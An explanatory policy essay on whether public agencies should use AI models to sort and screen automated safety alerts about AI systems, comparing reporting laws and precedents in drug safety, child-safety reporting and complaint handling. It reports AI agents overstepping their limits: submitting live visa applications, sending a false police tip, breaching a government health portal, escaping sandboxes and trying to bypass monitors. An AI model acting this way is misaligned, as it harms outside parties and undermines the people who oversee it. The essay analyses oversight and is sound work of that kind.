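# Regulators' use of AI models to triage automated AI safety alerts

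## Safety alerts about AI systems and how an agency sorts them

Public agencies in Europe and the United States have begun to receive reports of AI systems that behaved dangerously or exceeded limits their operators had set. People still write most of these reports, after the event. Monitoring software can send similar alerts automatically whenever one of its rules is triggered, and an agency that accepted them could soon have more than its staff can read. One proposal is to have AI models do part of the triage, which means deciding which alerts people read first, who reads them, and which ones the agency sets aside. A triage model is the language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) or classifier (a program that assigns each item to a category) that an agency uses for this work.

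Few writers have defended using AI models to triage alerts about AI systems specifically. Most of the practical experience comes from drug safety, complaint handling and public databases of AI incidents, where the messages resemble AI alerts but are not identical to them.

### What reaches an agency

An alert is a message, often from software, saying that an AI system (the monitored system) may have behaved dangerously or outside its limits. For example, a company testing an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a web browser) can run software that compares the agent's actions with a list of permitted ones and sends an alert whenever an action is not on the list. Nobody has checked such an alert when it arrives. An incident report is a written account of an event by someone who has usually looked into it at least a little. Rules require companies to file some incident reports.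 Others are tips from members of the public, who mostly have no access to the system's logs.

A single incident report can cover events that would have set off many automated alerts. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted real visa applications to the US State Department (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the live form and used that. It submitted one application in May and nineteen in August, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*; the department processed none of them. The department received one incident report from Anthropic, on 8 October. Software that checked outgoing traffic against a list of permitted addresses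 could have sent up to twenty alerts, the first of them in May.

In the other episode, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. For more than two months, the police had the tip but no incident report identifying it as AI-written. A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and almost all of this delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

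In late 2026, companies already file incident reports under several sets of rules, and the public can send tips through a few official channels. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports from both developers and the public. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person complain to a national market surveillance authority, a body that polices product safety.

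Automated alerts exist too, but inside companies. In October three US agencies recommended monitoring for unexpected activity. They were NIST, which develops technical standards, the NSA, which handles signals intelligence, and CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks and infrastructure. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses the organisations that train and test agents, and leaves them to run the monitors. Nvidia has launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for internal controls that would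 catch models entering systems in unexpected ways. None of these arrangements sends the software's output to a regulator, and a direct feed of automated alerts to a public agency is still only a possibility.

Near-miss reports are the most likely link between raw alerts and finished incident reports, because a near-miss is much closer to a raw alert. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator imposed. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies invite companies to share both kinds with NIST and the NSA after meeting their legal duties, according to the summary of the practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If companies took the invitation seriously, they would presumably draft many of their near-miss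 reports straight from monitoring logs, and the number of reports would depend on how sensitively they had set the monitors.

### Who must report, to whom, and by when

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the largest models on the market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, sets the deadlines in days, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to decide on loans or job applications. The Act itself sets the deadlines for these providers, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes them. In the United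 States, the main state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Under the code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies since August 2025 |
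| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply (December 2027 and August 2028) |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
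| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House instruction | AI developers, to federal officials | At once | Public since 9 October 2026; no known penalty |

The entry for Article 73 gives a different date from older guides. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said that the rules would apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, then entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, so regular reports under it are unlikely before those duties apply, whatever the article's formal starting date.

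The White House instruction is the hardest of the five to classify. On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Five days later, the news site Axios published a statement in which the task force told developers to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. According to Aydogan, the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) confirms the instruction and calls it a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI firms.

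Later events suggest that reporting serious events to Washington is more a political demand on developers than a legal duty. The key practices of 16 October are voluntary. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a day after their release, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the task force's vice chair reported progress in mid-November on national standards for developers' incident reports, so no finished standard existed by then. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says officials also urged agencies that month to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months, to encourage reporting. Developers therefore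 have a strong reason to report a serious event, but no settled format for doing so.

The state laws may not last in their current form. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for Congress to write the California and New York rules, along with an Illinois bill, into federal law and then bar states from making their own. This would change who receives the reports more than it would change their content.

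The duties also have different triggers. The EU Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Commission's draft reading, an indirect causal link is enough. The American definition of a control incident depends on the agent's conduct and applies even if the agent affected no one outside the company. The visa applications fit the American definition well, but no one has reported that they caused any of the four European outcomes. An agency that borrowed a triage model from across the Atlantic would have to change the categories before it could use the output.

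### One alert, from intake to escalation

Suppose an agency did receive an automated alert about an event like the one involving the visa applications. The alert contains the time, the name of the monitored system, the rule that fired ("outgoing data to an address not on the list"), the address, and forty lines of the agent's log.

At intake the agency records the message, confirms who sent it and puts its contents into standard fields. Ordinary software does this well when every sender uses the same format. When formats differ, a language model can extract the date, the system and the harm from free text, translate the message, and mark which fields are empty. Empty fields are normal at this stage. Under the European code, a provider's first report covers seven items, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved, and the provider states only what it knows. The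 root-cause analysis can follow later.

The duplicate check determines whether the agency already has this message or another about the same event. Identical copies are easy to find. To find differently worded messages about the same event, a model can turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists, and propose the closest earlier messages as possible matches. European reporting requires a lot of this matching even without automated alerts, because one incident leads to an initial report, an update every four weeks until the provider resolves it, and a final report within sixty days after that. act legal remarks that one would expect the Commission's template to have a clear field for the report's status. Without such a field, a person or a program has to work out from the text that a new document continues an old case.

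Clustering groups alerts that describe the same event or the same kind of fault. The nineteen August applications are separate submissions, so a duplicate check should leave them apart, but they belong in one group with the single application from May. A person reading in order of arrival might miss the link across three months, but a comparison of embeddings would probably find it. The same applies to the 53 cases OpenAI disclosed, mentioned by ITWeb, in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Clustering can do more than shorten the queue, since Hoefer argues that a body of such reports can show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. But if an alert about a new fault is wrongly placed in a large, familiar cluster, it will look like another copy of something the agency already understands.

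Classification assigns the alert to a category: control incident, near-miss, cybersecurity incident, or nothing of concern. A model can output a label and a score for how well the label fits. The category definitions complicate this. Under the federal practices, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that followed a prompt injection (text in a document that a language model treats as an instruction instead of as material to assess) has not caused a control incident in the primary sense. The forty lines of log may not show whether this happened, because the planted text could be in a web page that the agent opened an hour before the excerpt begins. For some alerts the right output is "cannot tell from this message", so an agency would need to give the model that option and decide how to handle the alerts that receive it.

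Ranking puts the alerts in the order in which people will read them. A model can score each alert by itself, or compare alerts two at a time and build the order from the results. Both methods need a standard of severity, and the United States does not have an official one yet. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to set up severity scoring, and list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. The European reporting deadlines would work badly as a severity scale. A provider has two days to report disrupted infrastructure and ten to report a death, an order that makes sense only if the deadlines reflect how fast a harm might spread rather than how grave it is.

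Routing sends the alert to the responsible office, and often to more than one. In the United States, a cybersecurity incident goes to CISA and law enforcement, while voluntary information on control incidents and near-misses goes to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The visa applications also concerned the State Department because the model had used its website. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else through their own channels. Once an alert is classified correctly, fixed rules can handle most of the routing, and a model helps mainly with cases that fit two rules at once.

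Escalation brings the alert to an official with the power to act. Within seven days of receiving a report, the authority may order measures under Article 73, including recalls and withdrawal from the market. A model can page the duty officer and draft a summary, but the order to the company must come from someone with legal authority. Speed is a fair argument for letting a model do those tasks, because participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

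An alert can also be closed before it completes the sequence, which here means that its handling ends without a person having read it. This can happen at almost any step, because the alert is taken for a duplicate, is the fortieth member of a cluster, is labelled "nothing of concern", or ranks so low that nobody reaches it. The agency records only some of these closures as decisions. The disagreement over triage models is largely about such closures. Some people want models to screen the alerts so that staff read only what the models pass on. Others want people to read every alert first. A third group would let models set the order of alerts but never close any.

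### Precision, recall and base rate

How much a closed alert matters depends on how often the model is wrong, and three quantities describe this. The base rate is the share of all incoming alerts that are serious. Recall is the share of serious alerts that the model flags for people to read. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are serious.

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 50 are serious, a base rate of 0.5%. Its triage model flags 90% of the serious alerts (its recall) and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

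| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
| Total | 443 | 9,557 | 10,000 |

The model flags 443 alerts and 45 of them are serious, so precision is about 10%. A reader who opens the flagged pile will find nine harmless alerts for each serious one. This surprises people who hear "90% recall" and "4% false positives" and expect a mostly reliable pile. The cause is the base rate. Harmless alerts outnumber serious ones by 199 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a large number. In general:

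precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same model, precision drops to about 1% if only 5 of the 10,000 alerts are serious and rises to 54% if 500 are. Precision in one stream is therefore a poor guide to precision in another unless the base rates are close, which matters a good deal when the evidence comes from drug safety or consumer complaints. For half of the flagged alerts to be serious at the original base rate, the agency would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45%, roughly a ninth of its model's current rate.

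Low precision may be quite tolerable, because the agency's staff read 443 alerts instead of 10,000 and still find 45 of the 50 that matter. Plain accuracy, the share of all alerts that the model sorts correctly, is a much worse guide. A model that never flagged anything would miss all 50 and still score 99.5%, higher than this model's 96%.

Most classifiers output a score, and the agency sets the threshold above which an alert is flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the serious alerts but also flags more harmless ones, so how low it can go depends on how many people are available to read them.

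The five missed alerts are among the 9,557 that the model did not flag, or about one in every 1,900. In practice the agency would not know that the model had missed five, or that there were 50 serious alerts that month. It would have to estimate both numbers by having people read a sample of the unflagged alerts.

It also matters which five alerts the model misses. If the nineteen August visa applications had each produced a serious alert, a model with 90% recall would have missed about two of them, but the agency would have lost almost no information, because the other seventeen would have pointed to the same fault. If each of the five missed alerts was the only one about a separate event, the agency has missed five events entirely, even though recall is still 90%. An agency that clusters its alerts can measure recall by event as well as by alert, which is closer to what it wants to know.

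## The case for letting models screen the alerts

An agency that receives more alerts than its staff can read will leave some unread whatever it does, and those alerts protect nobody. Letting a triage model screen the alerts and close most of them sounds reckless compared with having staff read everything, but such an agency doesn't have that option. If nobody chooses an order for the queue, it is usually the order of arrival, which puts a serious alert behind every trivial one that came in earlier.

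The hypothetical agency receives 10,000 alerts a month, 50 of them serious. If a reader needs ten minutes for each alert and has 120 hours a month for reading, one reader can get through 720 alerts and ten can get through 7,200. If they keep the other 2,800 for later, the backlog grows by that amount every month, and after half a year a new alert waits about ten weeks before anyone opens it. If they instead drop the unread alerts at the end of each month, they miss on average 14 of the 50 serious ones, compared with five for the triage model in the same example.

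| | Alerts read | Reading time | Serious alerts read | Serious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readers, in order of arrival | 7,200 | 1,200 hours | 36 | 14 |
| One reader, only what the model flags | 443 | 74 hours | 45 | 5 |

The result changes if the agency has more staff. Thirteen readers could open 9,360 alerts and would miss about three serious ones, fewer than the model would. Whether screening is worth its errors depends on how many alerts arrive and how many people can read them.

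Real queues can fail quickly once more cases arrive than staff can handle. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), answered 88% of complaints from the public within 90 days in late 2023 but only 12% a year later, against a target of 80%, according to ITPro's *ICO admits it's too slow dealing with complaints*. Over the same year, quarterly complaints rose by about 8% to just over 10,000. The ICO was also short of staff, so the extra complaints do not explain the whole drop, but every late case delays the ones behind it. The ICO said it was still putting urgent cases first, and it was recruiting 19 people and testing automated tools for administrative tasks.

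Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, list intake and triage by AI agents among the ways public services could absorb a surge in requests. They think wider use of agents could drastically raise throughput, but add that it lacks precedent and that the law often restricts automated decisions. They discuss requests from the public, such as benefit claims and court filings, but not alerts about AI systems.

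### How many events there are to report

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public count kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was logging more than 500 AI incidents and hazards a month by late 2023. An earlier copy of its page showed a total of about 19,011, with the newest entry dated 12 November 2026. When the newest entry was dated 2 December, the total was about 19,565, an increase of about 554 in roughly three weeks.

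The OECD's AI incident monitor covers events in the news rather than alerts, but it is a small working example of screening by software. Its data supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A model then writes the summary of each event and the reason for counting it, and the site marks both as AI-generated. No public body would pay people to read all of those articles.

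The numbers inside AI companies are larger. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had escaped sandboxes (closed-off test environments), hijacked websites and tried to bypass monitors, some in tests and some in the real world. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said the total could still grow considerably.

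OpenAI has already used AI to search this kind of material. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company went back through records of what its models had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so people could not have read all of it. The screening still left them with much to do. In a September statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said that it had to assess each case and expected the work to take months.

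The review is the closest real precedent for screening AI alerts, because the material concerned what AI agents had done. It also found an important case, an agent's breach of an Australian government health statistics portal in June. But Lehane's account includes no estimate of what the AI missed, and the company was searching its own records, which it could search again if it later learned it had missed something. A regulator that closed an alert might have nothing more to search than the forty lines of log that came with it.

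### Who would read them

The bodies closest to this work have small budgets. CAISSI, the US centre that assesses new AI models, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CAISSI evaluates models and is not a designated alert desk, so its budget is weak evidence of how many alerts the government could read. It does suggest that an alert desk would have few technical specialists to borrow.

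CISA, which receives reports of cybersecurity incidents, has lost a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The administration has proposed further cuts to the agency, and in January 2025 it cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

Some governments don't even have a proper channel for receiving alerts. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its health portal in September by writing to a public mailbox. A message sent there arrives with ordinary correspondence and gets urgent attention only if the person who opens it recognises what it is.

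### What bodies with larger streams do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives adverse event reports, which are accounts of harm that followed the use of a medicine, vaccine, device or other product. The FDA used to process about 6 million of these reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to operate, nearly four times CAISSI's budget. A single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), is replacing those databases.

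On its page about AEMS, the FDA says it uses AI to redact confidential details and to digitise documents into usable data. Neither task determines which reports people read. The agency warns that the system contains many duplicate and incomplete reports, and that it has not verified their contents. FDA staff also have a language model called Elsa. When it launched Elsa, the FDA said the model could summarise adverse events and that the agency was already using it to identify high-priority inspection targets. Choosing inspection targets is a form of ranking, but the FDA did not say that Elsa ranked adverse event reports or closed any.

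The FDA's reports, the largest product safety stream in this comparison, therefore offer only modest support for letting models screen alerts. Language models help FDA staff read reports, but the agency does not claim to let the models decide which reports go unread. The FDA also looks for patterns across many reports of the same reaction, whereas the first alert about a new kind of AI failure may be the only one of its kind.

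The closest match to a feed of machine-generated alerts is the CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs it with support from the Justice Department. Federal law requires online companies to report such material when they become aware of it, and many can find it automatically by comparing files with a list of known ones. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent about 21.18 million reports that year and the public sent about 170,000. Just over 300 companies reported anything, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. A feed of AI alerts would probably be just as lopsided, since only a few companies develop frontier models.

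NCMEC deals with duplicates first. Its analysts label images and videos they have not seen before with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence. Software then computes a hash of each labelled file, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and uses it to recognise the file when another company reports it. This greatly reduces how much analysts have to view. Companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over twenty years.

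NCMEC also sorts reports by how much police can do with them. A report with enough information to act on, such as user details and a possible location, becomes a referral. NCMEC marks a report as informational if it has too little information or contains imagery that many others have already reported, though police can still see the report. NCMEC finds the most urgent cases through company notifications, internal alerts and manual review. It escalated more than 53,000 reports this way in 2025, about one in 400.

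This is good evidence that an organization can handle over 20 million reports if software deals with the duplicates, but weaker evidence for letting a language model judge new material. A hash match only means that an analyst has already examined the same file, and NCMEC describes no language model that ranks or closes reports. Two alerts about the same fault in an AI agent would rarely be identical, so an agency would have to match them by meaning, and a model that does this can be wrong about an alert that no person has seen.

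Getting companies to send better reports is a cheaper remedy than screening, and NCMEC also tries this with the CyberTipline. In 2025, more than 10% of the companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack detail, and it publishes a list of those that left out this information in more than half of their reports. The list includes X.AI, Character Technologies and Amazon's AI services. NCMEC says the reports from X.AI and Amazon's AI services improved significantly in early 2026.

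### Complaints that people write with AI

AI can also increase the number of messages an agency receives by making them easier to write. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It received more than 6.6 million in 2025, up from nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and 1.6 million in 2023, according to its annual report (CFPB, 2026), as cited in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) notes that the bureau's workforce was shrinking at the same time.

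It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI. According to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, the bureau said that credit repair firms, which people pay to clean up their credit records, were using AI to mass-produce disputes. But PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the bureau also attributed the rise to many overlapping factors. Complaints about credit reporting rose from 150,000 in 2019 to 5 million in 2025, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period.

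The bureau copes mainly by passing complaints on. It sent 90% of the 2025 complaints to the companies concerned, referred 3% to other agencies and found 7% not actionable. It has also made filing harder by checking identities and addresses and requiring consumers to go through the ordinary dispute process first. Neither approach would help much with AI alerts, because the developer is usually the one who sent the alert, and identity checks wouldn't reduce the alerts from a genuine company whose monitors go off too often.

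Credit bureaus have tried a crude form of automatic screening. Their software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences, according to Mondaq, and the CFPB has acknowledged that this causes problems when consumers draft complaints with ChatGPT. Two people with real grievances may get similar wording from the same chatbot. A similar filter could reject alerts that AI companies drafted with the same model.

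In the UK, AI seems to have made complaints much longer and somewhat more numerous. Transport for London logged 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, a record but only 5% above the previous peak. The head of a body that represents council lawyers says a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about twenty. Both figures appear in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, up 10%, and began to queue new cases. Haines reports in *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* that one of the ombudsman's directors named AI-written submissions as a cause. Schmitz and colleagues found a similar pattern across 11 countries. Of the 84 surges that officials or reputable outside sources linked to AI use, 90% involved more complex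 requests and 60% involved a greater number of them.

Automated alerts would be the opposite, short and very numerous. The complaint figures are therefore better evidence for using models to summarise than for using them to screen. Governments have so far used AI in similarly limited ways. They introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, and nearly all handled a single step, such as gauging the sentiment of public comments. Schmitz and colleagues also found that the strain has been moderate so far, and they think an acute operational collapse is unlikely.

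### Whether event counts overstate what agencies would receive

The weak point of the volume argument is that most of the events in the large counts would never reach a regulator. Mills herself reports that some of the tens of thousands of incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and that most are not known to have caused harm. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), Anthropic rated all of the attempts as low severity because the model had crossed a weak boundary,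 changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

Public disclosures are far fewer. On 16 September, OpenAI described six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Mother Jones. The Philadelphia tip and the twenty visa applications each reached the authorities as a single incident report.

The OECD count is just as poor a guide to an agency's intake. Its entries for the first two days of December include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and fake photographs that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors. The AI Incident Database, an edited collection, grows much more slowly. It added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, or about 36 a month (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). This number doesn't measure how often incidents happen either, because it depends partly on which older cases the editors choose to work through (AI Incident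 Database, 2026).

A supporter of screening can reply that regulators receive few incident reports because companies have already triaged the incidents, by their own criteria and at their own pace. OpenAI identified the Australian breach in August and told the government on 10 September, and Lehane accepts that it should have been much faster. A developer may well use a model to decide what its staff review, as OpenAI did. Keeping models out of the agency would not change that, and the agency would have no say in how the developer's model was set up.

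A senior Singaporean minister said in October that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, according to The Straits Times. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does. A company that reports at once has less time to weed out false alarms, so governments that ask for speed will probably get more reports, of lower quality.

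A new legal duty can have the same effect. In 2024, the US Congress required online companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well as abuse imagery. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC largely credits the law for the increase in trafficking reports and says it is starting to see a more realistic picture of the problem.

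The strength of this reply depends on what agencies ask for. If companies had passed on 1% of, say, 30,000 internal events, agencies would have received 300 reports, which a small team could have read without a model. If agencies had asked for every alert, they would have received at least 30,000, plus the false alarms that companies had already thrown out. The number of incident reports that companies file today does not justify screening them with a model, but the number of alerts in a direct automated feed might.

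No agency has such a feed yet, which is a reason to wait. But extra capacity takes time to build, and Schmitz and colleagues think that agencies are unlikely to manage it once a surge has begun. Agencies can still limit what comes in at that point, for example by capping the number of submissions from each sender. A cap on safety alerts would turn away everything above the limit, however serious, without a person or a model having looked at it.

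## The case for people as first readers

The opposing position is that a person should read every alert before the agency sets it aside. Few people have argued for either position on AI alerts in particular.

The argument for having people read alerts first is that the most serious ones are rare and may look like nothing the agency has seen before. An agency can test a triage model only on alerts it already has, so it knows least about how the model will handle a new kind of failure. An experienced reader who finds an alert odd can call someone about it, even if it fits no category.

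One miss can also cost more than years of saved labour. The hypothetical agency would need 14 readers to open all 10,000 alerts each month, but only one for the 443 that its model flags. If a reader costs $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), screening saves about $1.95 million a year. The model misses 60 serious alerts a year, so the agency saves $32,500 per missed alert. A serious failure could easily do more damage than that, though the miss matters only if a prompt reading would have prevented some of the harm. The comparison also depends on volume. With a hundred times as many alerts and the same 50 serious ones each month, the saving per missed alert would be about $3.3 million, and reading everything would take nearly 1,400 people.

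The accountability argument would hold even if the model made fewer mistakes than people do. When an agency sets a warning aside and someone is later harmed, courts and legislators will want to know who made that decision and why. If an official made it, they can question that person. A triage model leaves a score, and a language model can add a written explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the score.

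The official who approved the model and set its threshold chose a policy for thousands of alerts and never considered the one that mattered. Supporters of screening can answer that this was still an official's decision, but their better argument is that software can log every step, while a tired reader may not remember why he or she dismissed an alert months earlier. People-first reading therefore provides accountability only if readers write down their reasons, which adds to the time each alert takes.

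### The Medicare portal notice

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal left an unusually full record of how an agency handled a warning about an AI agent. In November 2026, after a senator's request, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (most accounts say 18 June). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in the mailbox for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the email the next afternoon in their daily check. They began to validate the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday.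 The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Interval | Length | Could a triage model at the agency have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's entry to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | No, the agency had received nothing |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | No |
| Email's arrival to first reading | 35.5 hours | Yes, by nearly all of it |
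| First reading to confirmation | 4 days | Perhaps, by starting the work before the weekend |
| Confirmation to the Prime Minister's office | 4 days | Very little; a rule about whom to tell would do more |

About 83 of the 92 days passed before the agency had anything to triage. If a model had flagged the email at once, staff could have started on Thursday morning and might have finished by Friday, saving about four days. The confirmation needed penetration testers, who probe systems for weaknesses, and a model that only reads messages can't do that work.

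Cheaper changes could have saved the same four days. Services Australia could have forwarded the mailbox to its security operations centre, which already worked around the clock. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could manage the mailbox better. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes.

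The longer delays needed other remedies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. A legal deadline would deal with that. Better monitoring of the portal might have caught the intrusion in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

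A model might not have flagged the email. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and a small test file, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called the impact relatively minor. A model that scored the message by harm could reasonably have put it in the middle of the queue. The email was important because an AI company's own model had found the flaw and used it, which may have been the first case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

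The people who read the email don't seem to have grasped this quickly either. On the Monday, the agency's head of information security alerted colleagues to "a potential vulnerability", and Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The agency's first readers were people throughout, and they did not lose the warning, but for several days they handled it much like a tip about any software flaw.

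### Better reports instead of a screening model

A structured form could have made the unusual part of the email hard to overlook. If the sender had to answer "Did an AI system do this without instructions?", ordinary software could send every "yes" straight to a duty officer. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that AI incident reports contain a standard set of information. It also wants the law to require companies to report incidents, because voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. Under its proposal, an independent board would investigate the significant cases.

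CSET does not propose these measures to replace screening by models. It also recommends exploring automated data collection, which could produce the volume of data that makes reading everything so hard.

Named contact points would let companies avoid using a public mailbox, but they only work if companies write to them. In September 2025, an outage at the Australian telecoms company Optus affected calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number. Optus sent its first notices to an old government address that nobody monitored, and they went unnoticed for over 24 hours, according to iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to first notify gov of Triple Zero*. The telecoms regulator had published the correct addresses on its website, and the law required companies to use them. An agency therefore has to close or forward its old mailboxes as well as announce new ones.

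Regulators could also require companies to grade their own alerts and explain each grade. Companies know their systems best, but they have an interest in choosing a low grade, and early information is often wrong. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI's public account said the model had retrieved some, as Bot Mutiny notes. OpenAI also waited until 24 September to tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about activity on the institute's site, because it did not meet the company's disclosure thresholds. OpenAI has not said what those thresholds are. An agency that relied on companies' grades would need to check some of the low ones and penalise a company that repeatedly understated them.

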